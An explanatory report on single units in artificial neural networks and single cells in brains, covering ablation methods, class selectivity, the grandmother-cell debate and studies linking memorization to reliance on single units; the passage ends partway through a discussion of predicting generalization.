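# Single Units in Neural Networks: Weight Structure, Importance for Classification and Interpretable Roles

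## Units, weights and what it means for a unit to matter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing elements, called units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the weights until the network performs some task, such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. Networks vary widely in size. The digit classifier in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) has 30 units between its input and output, while a language model examined in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) has 8,960 in every layer.

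Researchers who have examined these units one at a time, much as a neuroscientist records from one brain cell, disagree about what they found. Some hold that single units have roles a person can name and that the network depends on them. Others think the information is spread over so many units that no single one matters much. To learn how much a unit matters, a researcher normally has to disable it and test the network again, once for every unit. Predicting a unit's importance from its weights alone would save that work, and Meyes and colleagues believed they had found a way to do it.

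### How a unit computes

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a unit as a function of the form σ(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each input in x by a weight in w, adds up the products, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies an activation function σ to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Most of the image networks discussed here use ReLU as σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit has weights (3, −1) and bias 0.5, inputs of (1, 2) give 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its activation is 1.5. Inputs of (1, 4) give −0.5, so its activation is 0.

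Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats everything before the final layer as the network's representation of the input, and the final layer as a linear predictor that uses this representation. In a classifier, the final layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

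A hidden unit has weights on two sides. Its incoming weights multiply its inputs and determine what activates it. Its outgoing weights multiply its activation and determine how it affects later units. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes the same distinction for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers contain blocks of hidden units called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, in which each unit has one row of incoming weights and one column of outgoing weights. These units are usually called neurons, so this report uses "cell" for a neuron in a brain.

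A convolutional network for images applies a filter, a small grid of weights, at every position of the image. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this amounts to many copies of one unit that share the same weights and detect the same feature in different places. Together, their activations form a feature map. Because the copies share their weights, researchers commonly count the whole map as one unit. Its incoming weights are the filter, and its outgoing weights are the parts of the next layer's filters that are applied to this map. This is why the pruning method in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) deletes those parts along with the filter itself.

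Training starts from random weights. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), for example, uses weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Training then changes all the weights in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Nobody assigns a role to any unit, so any role a unit has comes from training. Dropout and batch normalization, two common additions to training, come up repeatedly in the evidence on single units. Dropout, introduced in the same 2012 paper, omits each hidden unit at random (with probability 0.5 in that paper) on each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. Batch normalization, introduced in *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015),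 rescales each unit's weighted sum to mean zero and variance one over a small batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift.

### Four questions about one unit

Much of the disagreement over single units comes from running together four questions:

- What does the unit respond to? One answers this by recording its activation over many inputs.
- What do its weights look like? This requires no data at all, only the trained network.
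- What is lost without it? One has to disable the unit and measure the network's performance again.
- What does it add to the output? Here one multiplies its activation by its outgoing weights, with the network left intact.

*NEAT* (2025), a method for finding the neurons in a language model that matter to a concept, compares several measures of a neuron's importance: the fall in the log-probability of the predicted word when the neuron is removed, the size of its outgoing weights, the size of its activation, and the product of the last two. These measures need not rank neurons in the same order.

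A unit can respond strongly to cats without helping the network recognize them, because later layers may give its activation almost no weight. Even if the unit helps, the network may do as well without it, because other units may carry the same information. People still infer importance from the response, partly because training shaped the unit's incoming weights to lower the loss, and partly because a picture of what excites a unit is easy to make and pleasant to look at. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that such pictures encourage people to assume that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, an assumption that often goes untested. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Its activation tracked whether a passage was positive or negative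 in tone, but when Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly suffered.

A component's direct contribution to the output can also differ from the effect of removing it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They call the amount a layer adds to the score of the predicted word its direct effect, and the change in that score when they replace the layer's output its total effect. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also disrupt everything downstream. Outside the late layers, the two were also poorly correlated. Both results arose because later layers changed their own outputs in a way that made up for part of the damage. The experiments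 tested whole layers, but the same distinction applies to single neurons.

### Ablation and its choices

The standard way to find out what a network loses without a unit is ablation, a term from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablating part of a network to a lesion study, which damages a region of the brain and looks for a deficit in behaviour. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define the effect of an ablation as the performance of the network with the component ablated minus the performance of the full network. If performance is measured by loss, a positive difference means damage. Running an ablation requires several decisions.

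An experimenter can intervene on a unit's weights or on its activation. Meyes and colleagues set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. This effectively removes the unit in their digit network, which has no biases, because the weighted sum is then always zero. A unit with a positive bias would still output a constant. Batch normalization causes the same problem because its learned shift is added after the weighted sum. Meyes and colleagues later zeroed the weights and biases of filters in VGG-19, a large image network with batch normalization. Unless the normalization's own parameters were also set to zero, some feature maps may have output a constant instead of zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, avoided the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and clamping the activation to a fixed value.

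Ablation usually sets a unit's activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The main alternative is the unit's mean activation over some set of inputs. Others are its activation on a different input drawn at random (resample ablation) and its activation on a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect (counterfactual ablation). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the matched input, arguing that both zero and the mean can push activations outside their normal range.

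Li and Janson explain that the choice of replacement value can matter so much because replacement can have two effects. It removes the information the unit would have passed to later layers about the input, which is the effect one wants to measure. It may also insert false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing, and to limit it they search for the constant that raises the loss least. They tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss by 11.1 per cent as much as zero did, and by 33.0 per cent as much as the mean did. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero. However,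 these components were attention heads and entire MLP blocks, not single units, and Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero in image networks.

Experimenters also differ in how many units they remove at once. Meyes and colleagues ablated single units, then pairs, then groups of similar filters. Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. The effect of removing several units together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

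The last choice is whether to measure the damage by accuracy or by loss. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network classifies correctly. The drop in accuracy over all classes is the unit's overall importance, and the drop on a single class is its importance to that class. Loss is more sensitive because it also rises when the network becomes less sure of a right answer. Li and Janson compute the loss against the full network's own predictions rather than the correct labels, so an ablation that corrects a mistake counts as damage. This is suitable for explaining the network's behaviour but would mislead someone who wants to know how good the network is.

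### What removal does to the class scores

The effect of ablating a unit in the last hidden layer can be calculated exactly. Each class score is a constant plus the sum, over the units in that layer, of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight to that class. If a unit has activation a on some image, and v is the list of its outgoing weights, one for each class, then the unit contributes a times v to the scores. Clamping its activation to zero removes that contribution and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the scores change by −a times v. Clamping it to another value m changes them by −(a − m) times v.

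Suppose a network gives an image scores of 4 for class A and 3 for class B, and so chooses A. A unit has activation 2 and outgoing weights (1.5, −0.5), which means that it supports A and opposes B. Its share is (3, −1). Without it the scores become (4 − 3, 3 + 1) = (1, 4), and the decision flips to B. Small changes to the example give quite different outcomes:

| Scores before | Outgoing weights v | Activation 2 replaced by | Scores after | Decision |
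|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | (1, 4) | flips to B |
| (4, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.8 | (3.7, 3.1) | stays A |
| (4, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | (1, 0) | stays A |
| (9, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | (6, 4) | stays A |

The second row is a mean ablation of a unit whose mean activation is 1.8, close to its value on this image. In the third row, the unit has large outgoing weights but raises both classes' scores equally, and only differences between scores affect the choice. In the fourth, A's lead was large enough that the network still chose A after the ablation. Accuracy would not change in that case, but if A is correct, the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, would rise from about 0.002 to 0.127.

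A unit's overall importance combines many such cases, so it depends on which images activate the unit and how strongly, how much its outgoing weights differ between classes, and how close the decisions were to begin with. The incoming weights affect importance only through the activation a. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias have the same activation on every image, but one may decide the outcome while the other, with equal outgoing weights to all classes, changes no decision. Incoming weights alone can therefore predict importance only if training has made them related to the outgoing weights, which has to be tested by experiment.

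In earlier layers the formula does not give the whole effect, because the change passes through further weights and ReLUs before it reaches the scores. Language models are a partial exception. Their neurons add to a running sum that leads directly to the output, and Oskin uses this to split a word's score into signed contributions from single components. But the model rescales the sum before computing the scores, and McGrath and colleagues show that contributions add up linearly only while the scaling factor stays fixed. Removing a neuron can change that factor and what later layers do.

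### Reading the correlations

Most of the evidence on what predicts importance consists of correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient first replaces the values with their ranks, so it measures only whether units that rank high on one list also rank high on the other, and a single extreme unit distorts it less.

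*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses Pearson's coefficient to compare the accuracy lost under zero ablation with the accuracy lost under mean ablation in several language models. In five of them, where mean activations were close to zero, the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999, so the two methods produced almost the same pattern of accuracy loss. In GPT-2, where mean activations were often further from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

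A low coefficient may also reflect a noisy measurement of importance. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* scored the importance of individual neurons to reasoning on two separate halves of the data, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.059, barely above chance. It reached 0.781 only for groups of about 100 neurons. No property of a neuron's weights could predict a score that is not reproducible across halves of the data. Importance is easier to measure in small image classifiers, where removing one of thirty units can lower accuracy by many percentage points.

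## The grandmother cell: the case for and against one cell per concept

Neuroscientists were arguing about single brain cells long before anyone ablated a unit in an artificial network. One extreme position in that argument is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical cell that responds to one particular person or object, such as one's grandmother, and stands for it alone. In its strict form the thesis makes three claims about a concept X:

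- Selectivity: some cell responds to X, however X is presented, and to nothing else.
- Uniqueness: no other cell does this.
- Dependence: recognizing X depends on that cell, so a person who lost it would no longer recognize X.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A cell might respond only to X while a million others do the same, or it might be the only such cell and still play no part in recognizing X. Most defenders of grandmother cells allow many cells for each concept. In their version, recognition depends on the group as a whole.

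A code with a dedicated cell (or group of cells) for each thing is called localist. In a distributed code, a pattern over many cells identifies each thing, and each cell takes part in the patterns of many things. A sparse code activates only a few cells for each thing, but each cell still serves several. Ten cells that are either on or off show the difference:

| Code | Cells active for each thing | Things the ten cells can tell apart | Things each cell responds to |
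|---|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sparse | 2 | 45 | 9 |
| Dense distributed | 5 | 252 | 126 |

Researchers use "sparse" and "distributed" in different ways, as Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) point out in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, count sparse codes as one kind of distributed code, while other writers treat the two as opposites. Some of the dispute over grandmother cells comes from this difference in usage.

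### Gnostic neurons, Portnoy's mother and the neuron doctrine

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed such cells in earnest in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and had suggested that each stage of vision combines the outputs of the previous stage into something more complex. Konorski extended this hierarchy. People perceive whole faces, animals and objects rather than edges and corners, so he assumed that single cells at the highest levels each respond to one such perception. He called them gnostic neurons, from the Greek word for knowledge. He also cited evidence that brain damage can leave people able to see but unable to recognize a certain kind of thing, so his argument already included a version of the dependence claim.

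The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. Discover's *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?* retells it. Alexander Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's then-new novel, is tormented by thoughts of his mother. A neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch, who has discovered 18,000 cells that respond uniquely to a person's mother, cures Portnoy by removing all of them, then moves on to grandmothers. The joke therefore has thousands of cells per concept, not one, and the surgeon tests them by ablation.

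In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a more moderate view, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He thought that only a small proportion of cells are active at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and that each of them "says a lot when it is active". Barlow's "cardinal cells" work in small groups, so his view is closer to sparse coding than to one cell per concept. The grandmother cell, meanwhile, came to stand for an absurd idea. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, it never succeeded as a theory, but reports of strikingly selective cells in human patients repeatedly revived it.

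### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people whose epilepsy resists drugs, to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrodes' tips can pick up the firing of single cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients, with the wires in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for forming memories. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, building, animal or object that had made a cell fire.

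They recorded 993 signals, 343 of them from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each typically responded to only about 3 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

The best known is a cell in one patient's left hippocampus. It responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session. It fired about five spikes on average for a picture of Aniston and was otherwise almost silent. The researchers scored each cell by the probability that a random picture of the person produces more firing than a random picture of anything else. The Aniston cell scored 1.00 and the median for the 51 cells was 0.94, where chance is 0.5.

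A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. These have no visual feature in common. Another recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had taken both buildings for the opera house, so the response followed what the patient believed the picture showed. This is good evidence for half of the selectivity claim, that a cell can respond to a thing however it is presented.

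The evidence was much weaker for the other half of the claim, that the cell responds to nothing else. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or objects. In an experiment the next day, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. No recording could count against selectivity if the concept could be redrawn after every new response, for example by saying that the cell's real concept was something like "the blonde women in *Friends*". The cell also failed to respond to some pictures of Aniston, those showing her together with Brad Pitt.

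Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves rejected the idea that each cell codes for one thing. They tested only a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognize, in sessions of about half an hour. If each cell responded to a single thing, they would almost never have found a picture that made a cell respond.

### How many things one cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2006) turned that remark into an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They define a cell's sparseness *a* as the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that the cell responds to. If a person can recognize U things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/U, while a cell in a fully distributed code has *a* of about 1/2.

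A cell with sparseness *a* responds to any one picture with probability *a*, so if the pictures are independent, it responds to at least one of S pictures with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^S. A typical session had 88 pictures and 42 recorded cells, counting each signal as one cell. An earlier estimate put the number of objects an adult recognizes, U, at 10,000 to 30,000. A grandmother cell responds to only one of these objects, so its sparseness is 1/U. If U is 10,000, such a cell would respond to at least one of the 88 pictures with a probability of just under 0.9 per cent, and 42 of them would give about 0.37 responsive cells per session. If U is 30,000, the figure is 0.12. The actual average was 7.9 responsive cells per session. The book chapter *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, which is sympathetic to the idea of such cells, concedes that the hit rate for finding them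 seems too high.

To estimate *a*, Waydo and colleagues first treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update on the responses. For one cell that responds to s of S pictures, the probability density of *a* is proportional to *a*^s(1 − *a*)^(S − s), which peaks at s/S. If a perfect grandmother cell were tested with 100 pictures, one of which showed the only thing it responds to, the curve would peak at 1 per cent, far above 1/U. We can learn little more than this from a single cell. Suppose a cell responds to 0.5 per cent of all things, or 100 out of 20,000. Even if the 80 other pictures used to test the Aniston cell had all been of different things, there would be about a two-in-three chance that such a cell responded to none of them.

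The researchers therefore pooled 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The mean estimate of *a* was 0.54 per cent with a strict definition of a response and 1.2 per cent with a looser one. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent. At 0.54 per cent, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 things. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion cells, so each thing activates about 5 million of them. Later estimates from the same group were lower. Plaut and McClelland cite two cells in a thousand from *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), and Zimmer (2009) reports one in a thousand, with each cell responding to a few dozen things.

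The estimate assumes that all the cells are equally sparse, and the data fit this only roughly. With *a* at 0.54 per cent, the formula predicts 16 responsive cells in a typical session, about twice as many as the researchers found. Yet 16.4 pictures produced a response, close to the predicted 17.9, so each responsive cell was responding to more pictures than expected. One explanation is that the cells differ considerably in selectivity. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argued from the 2005 recordings that there are two populations, one very sparse and one distributed, and that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient if distributed cells accompany it.

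The estimate could be too low, because some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive cells, the mean rose from 0.54 to 0.9 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, because the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may activate more cells than less familiar things do, and because the researchers could not count cells that never fired. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 cells can lie within range of an electrode, but researchers usually identify between one and five. A defender of selectivity could argue that each silent cell responds to one thing that the patient was never shown, and the recordings cannot rule this out. For the cells that did respond, though, strict selectivity is very unlikely.

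The claim that each concept has only one cell is much harder to defend. If each of 30,000 things had exactly one cell among a billion, a sample of 1,425 cells would contain 0.04 of those cells on average, and finding one would also require showing the patient the right picture. If every one of the billion cells were dedicated to a single thing, each thing would have more than 30,000 cells. Waydo and colleagues also consider that the cells might signal how recent or familiar a thing is. The system might then keep track of only a few hundred things at a time, with each cell responding to just one or a few of them, but millions of cells would still respond to each thing.

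### Bowers, Plaut and McClelland

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings like these are compatible with localist theories. His argument depends on a distinction between what a cell responds to and what it codes for. He illustrated it with a well-known model of reading, in which units for letters feed into a layer with one unit for each word. When the model reads "blur", the "blur" unit becomes strongly active, but the "blue" unit also becomes partly active because the two words share three letters. The "blue" unit responds to "blur" without coding for it. In the same way, a cell that responds to several faces might code for only one of them and respond to the others because they look similar. If so, counting the things a cell responds to does not refute localist coding.

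Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never says what "codes for" means. They suggest that he must mean where the network's knowledge is, which in these models is in the weights. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word exists only in the connections between the "time" unit and its letters, so removing that one unit removes the model's knowledge of the word. This is the dependence claim, and it is true here because McClelland and David Rumelhart built the model that way. But knowledge held by one unit and knowledge spread over many can both produce activity in many units, so a recording of activity is weak evidence for either.

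Plaut and McClelland also rejected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to in the sampling estimate might all be the same person. They replied that *a* is a proportion of distinct things. If each cell responded to only one, an *a* of at least 0.2 per cent would mean that a person can recognize at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few. This reply is sound if the cells cover everything a person can recognize, but weaker if they respond only to recent or familiar things.

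Their main objection concerns what counts as "one thing". Grandmothers are an easy case because people meet the same grandmother again and again. But Bowers had presumably never seen the particular slice of toast he ate at breakfast, so he must have recognized it through his experience of other slices. A single cell could represent toast in general, but people can tell apart different breads, degrees of toasting and spreads when they need to. Wherever the theorist stops assigning cells, some distinctions that matter in some situations will be lost. Alternatively, every slice ever seen could have its own cell, and all these cells could contribute to recognizing the next slice. But the knowledge would then be spread over many cells, and the code would no longer be localist. Distributed codes avoid the problem because similar things can have patterns that overlap to any degree.

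Bowers replies that his critics attack a theory nobody held. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* repeats that the theory is about familiar items, and that no one ever proposed cells for novel faces or unfamiliar words. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* adds that the main evidence against such cells comes from experiments with unfamiliar stimuli, which are irrelevant to the theory. This answers the objection about the individual slice of toast, but it does not explain which familiar categories get their own cell or how finely the brain divides them. The complaint about unfamiliar stimuli also does not apply to the estimate by Waydo and colleagues, whose patients saw celebrities, landmarks and family members.

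### Mixed selectivity

Both sides of that exchange were arguing about cells that respond to recognizable things. Many cells do not. A cell has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables at once, such as what an animal sees, what it is about to do and whether it expects a reward. Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues made the case for the importance of such cells in 2013, using recordings from monkeys. (Artificial networks have a counterpart in polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things.)

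A small example shows why mixing can be useful. Suppose an animal must respond to red circles and black squares, but not to red squares or black circles. One cell fires once for anything red, and another fires once for any circle. No weighted sum of these two cells can solve the task. For any weights, the totals for a red circle and a black square add up to the same amount as the totals for a red square and a black circle, so the first two totals cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. A third cell fires three times for a red circle and once for anything else. Subtracting the other two cells' responses from its response gives 1 for red circles and black squares, and 0 for the rest. The third cell responds to every picture, so no simple label fits it, but adding it lets a weighted sum solve the task.

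A study published in *Nature* in July 2026 suggests that cells of this kind are the norm in the mouse cortex. In "Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy", Lorenzo Posani, Shuqi Wang, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 14,000 cells from 43 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. The mice all did the same task, which The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes as turning a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward.

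The team asked whether the cells in each region fall into groups with similar responses, as one would expect if each cell had one of a few definite jobs. They found such groups only in the primary sensory areas; elsewhere the responses formed a continuous spread. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the cells nevertheless rarely duplicated one another, and that the team could often tell which region a cell came from by its responses. Any one variable is hard to read from a single cell but can be read from a population of cells.

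This counts against the view that specialized cells are typical and helps explain why they once seemed so. Researchers who lowered a single electrode into the brain could easily miss quieter cells with broad responses, and according to Fusi, researchers spent decades discarding cells whose responses they could not understand. However, the study is only an indirect test of grandmother cells. Turning a wheel for a reward does not involve recognizing familiar individuals, so the task would not have revealed a mouse cell dedicated to one particular cage-mate. Fusi acknowledges that cells might behave differently in more emotional, real-world situations. His group is now looking for similar results in humans.

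### Why recordings cannot show dependence

A cell's response does not show what would be lost without it, as with units in artificial networks. The cells that bring Jennifer Aniston's name to mind might get their information from the Aniston cell, or that cell might only help to store a memory of having seen her. Showing more pictures or recording with more electrodes would not settle which is true.

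Evidence from brain damage suggests that the cells recorded in 2005, the most famous candidates for grandmother cells, serve memory rather than recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving images. Such patients typically lose the ability to form new lasting memories. If so, as Plaut and McClelland point out, Bowers cannot count the hippocampal cells as evidence for his theory, which is about visual recognition. The theory could still be true of cells in the visual cortex.

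Damage to a whole brain region cannot show whether recognition depends on single cells. The strict claim, that it depends on one cell, is hard to believe when millions of cells respond to the same person. Testing the weaker claim, that it depends on a dedicated group of cells, would require the operation in Lettvin's joke, which means finding and removing every cell for one concept, and no others, then checking what the patient can no longer recognize. Surgeons cannot do this, but researchers can do it in an artificial network with a few lines of code, and they have done so with units that respond mainly to one class of image.

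## Class selectivity and the finding that it does not predict importance

Image classifiers often contain units that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated these units and found almost no relation between how selective a unit was and how much worse the network did without it. They also found that networks which memorize their training examples depend more on single units than networks which learn a general rule.

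### Measuring class selectivity

To score a unit, Morcos and colleagues took its mean activation for each class in the test set, after averaging over all positions if the unit was a feature map. If μ_max is the highest of these class means and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

ReLU activations are never negative, so the index lies between 0 and 1. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. An index of 0.8 means the highest class mean is nine times the mean for the other classes, and 0.9 means it is nineteen times.

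A unit with class means 9, 1 and 1 has a selectivity index of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A second unit has means 5, 5 and 1. The mean for the rest is 3, so its index is only (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25, although the unit separates the first two classes from the third. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does not penalize a unit for responding to several classes.

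Mutual information measures how much one learns about the class from the unit's activation. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write it as H(T) − H(T|Y), where T is the activation sorted into a few bins, Y is the class and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The two measures can disagree completely, as these four units show. Each is either on or off, and all classes are equally common:

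| Unit is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 class of 3 | 1 | 0.92 bits |
| 2 classes of 3 | 0.33 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 class of 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 bits |
| 500 classes of 1,000 | 0.33 | 1 bit |

### Do selective units detect objects?

A high class selectivity index may also exaggerate how well a unit picks out its class. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared the index with other measures in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used about 720,000 images that AlexNet classified correctly.

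Another measure was precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. The strictest measure was Bowers's localist criterion, which requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image from another class does. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No hidden unit met the localist criterion.

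Gale and colleagues concluded that the network had no object detectors in its hidden layers, although one unit looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies. That unit had a class selectivity index of 0.92, and Monarchs appeared in 59 of its 60 most activating images, a precision of 0.98. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the set did not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also reported that, at the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold showed something else.

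That percentage makes the unit look worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch. At the best threshold, the share of Monarchs above it was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images, so at least 82 per cent of Monarchs and at most 18 per cent of other images were above it. The unit's activation is good evidence that an image shows a Monarch butterfly, but it is not enough to identify one on its own.

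Gale and colleagues' criticism of the index itself is harder to answer. Because the index compares means, a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect score of 1 for that image's class. In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest index (0.94) had a precision of only 0.11. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans, at 14 per cent.

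Bowers and others had earlier found units that met the localist criterion in small networks trained to remember several words at once. Bowers argued that such a network needs dedicated units because overlapping patterns for several words would blend ambiguously. An image classifier handles one image at a time, so it does not face this problem. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of the memory networks might explain the difference instead.

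An ablation study using the index therefore compares more selective units with less selective ones, and there may be no true detectors among them.

### Memorizing networks depend more on single units

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. The first had two fully connected hidden layers and was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The third was a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers first asked how much each network relied on single directions, meaning single units or fixed weighted combinations of units.

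To produce networks that memorize, they shuffled the labels of some of the training images. A network can only classify a shuffled image correctly by memorizing its label, but the networks still reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on their training images. The researchers then ablated more and more units in random order and plotted training accuracy against the share removed. They did not use accuracy on new images because a network trained on random labels has nothing to generalize. They ablated units in every layer of the digit network, but only in the last three layers of the other two. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer.

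Ablating units one after another tests only the directions that correspond to single units, but a network might depend on particular combinations of units instead. To push a layer's activations in random directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units at once, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varies. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner, this time as the noise increased. Networks that memorize are therefore more fragile to random changes across a layer as well as to the loss of single units.

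They offered a rough explanation. A network that has found a rule can store it compactly, while a network that memorizes has to store something for each example. The memorizing network uses more of its capacity, and therefore more directions, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect a direction it uses.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. For each image they tested, they removed the units most important to it until the network's prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the units behind a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on other images less. A memorized label thus seems to depend on a few units that do little else, which fits the explanation by Morcos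 and colleagues.

Maini and colleagues also trained a network in which some units were active only for particular training examples. After training, switching those units off cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent.

### Predicting how well a network generalizes

Shuffled labels force a network to memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The networks shared one design and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks that generalized worse had a smaller area under the ablation curve, meaning that their accuracy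 held up less well. The networks formed distinct clusters rather than a smooth line, which the researchers thought might reflect the limited range of solutions that training found.

If robustness to ablation tracks generalization, one could choose between networks without setting aside any labelled test images. The researchers tried this in two ways:

- Early stopping means ending training before a network starts to overfit. In an MNIST network, the area under the ablation curve began to fall at the point where training loss and test loss began to diverge. The Spearman correlation between the area and test loss over the course of training was −0.728. (The paper's text gives this figure for the MNIST network, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives a CIFAR-10 network.)
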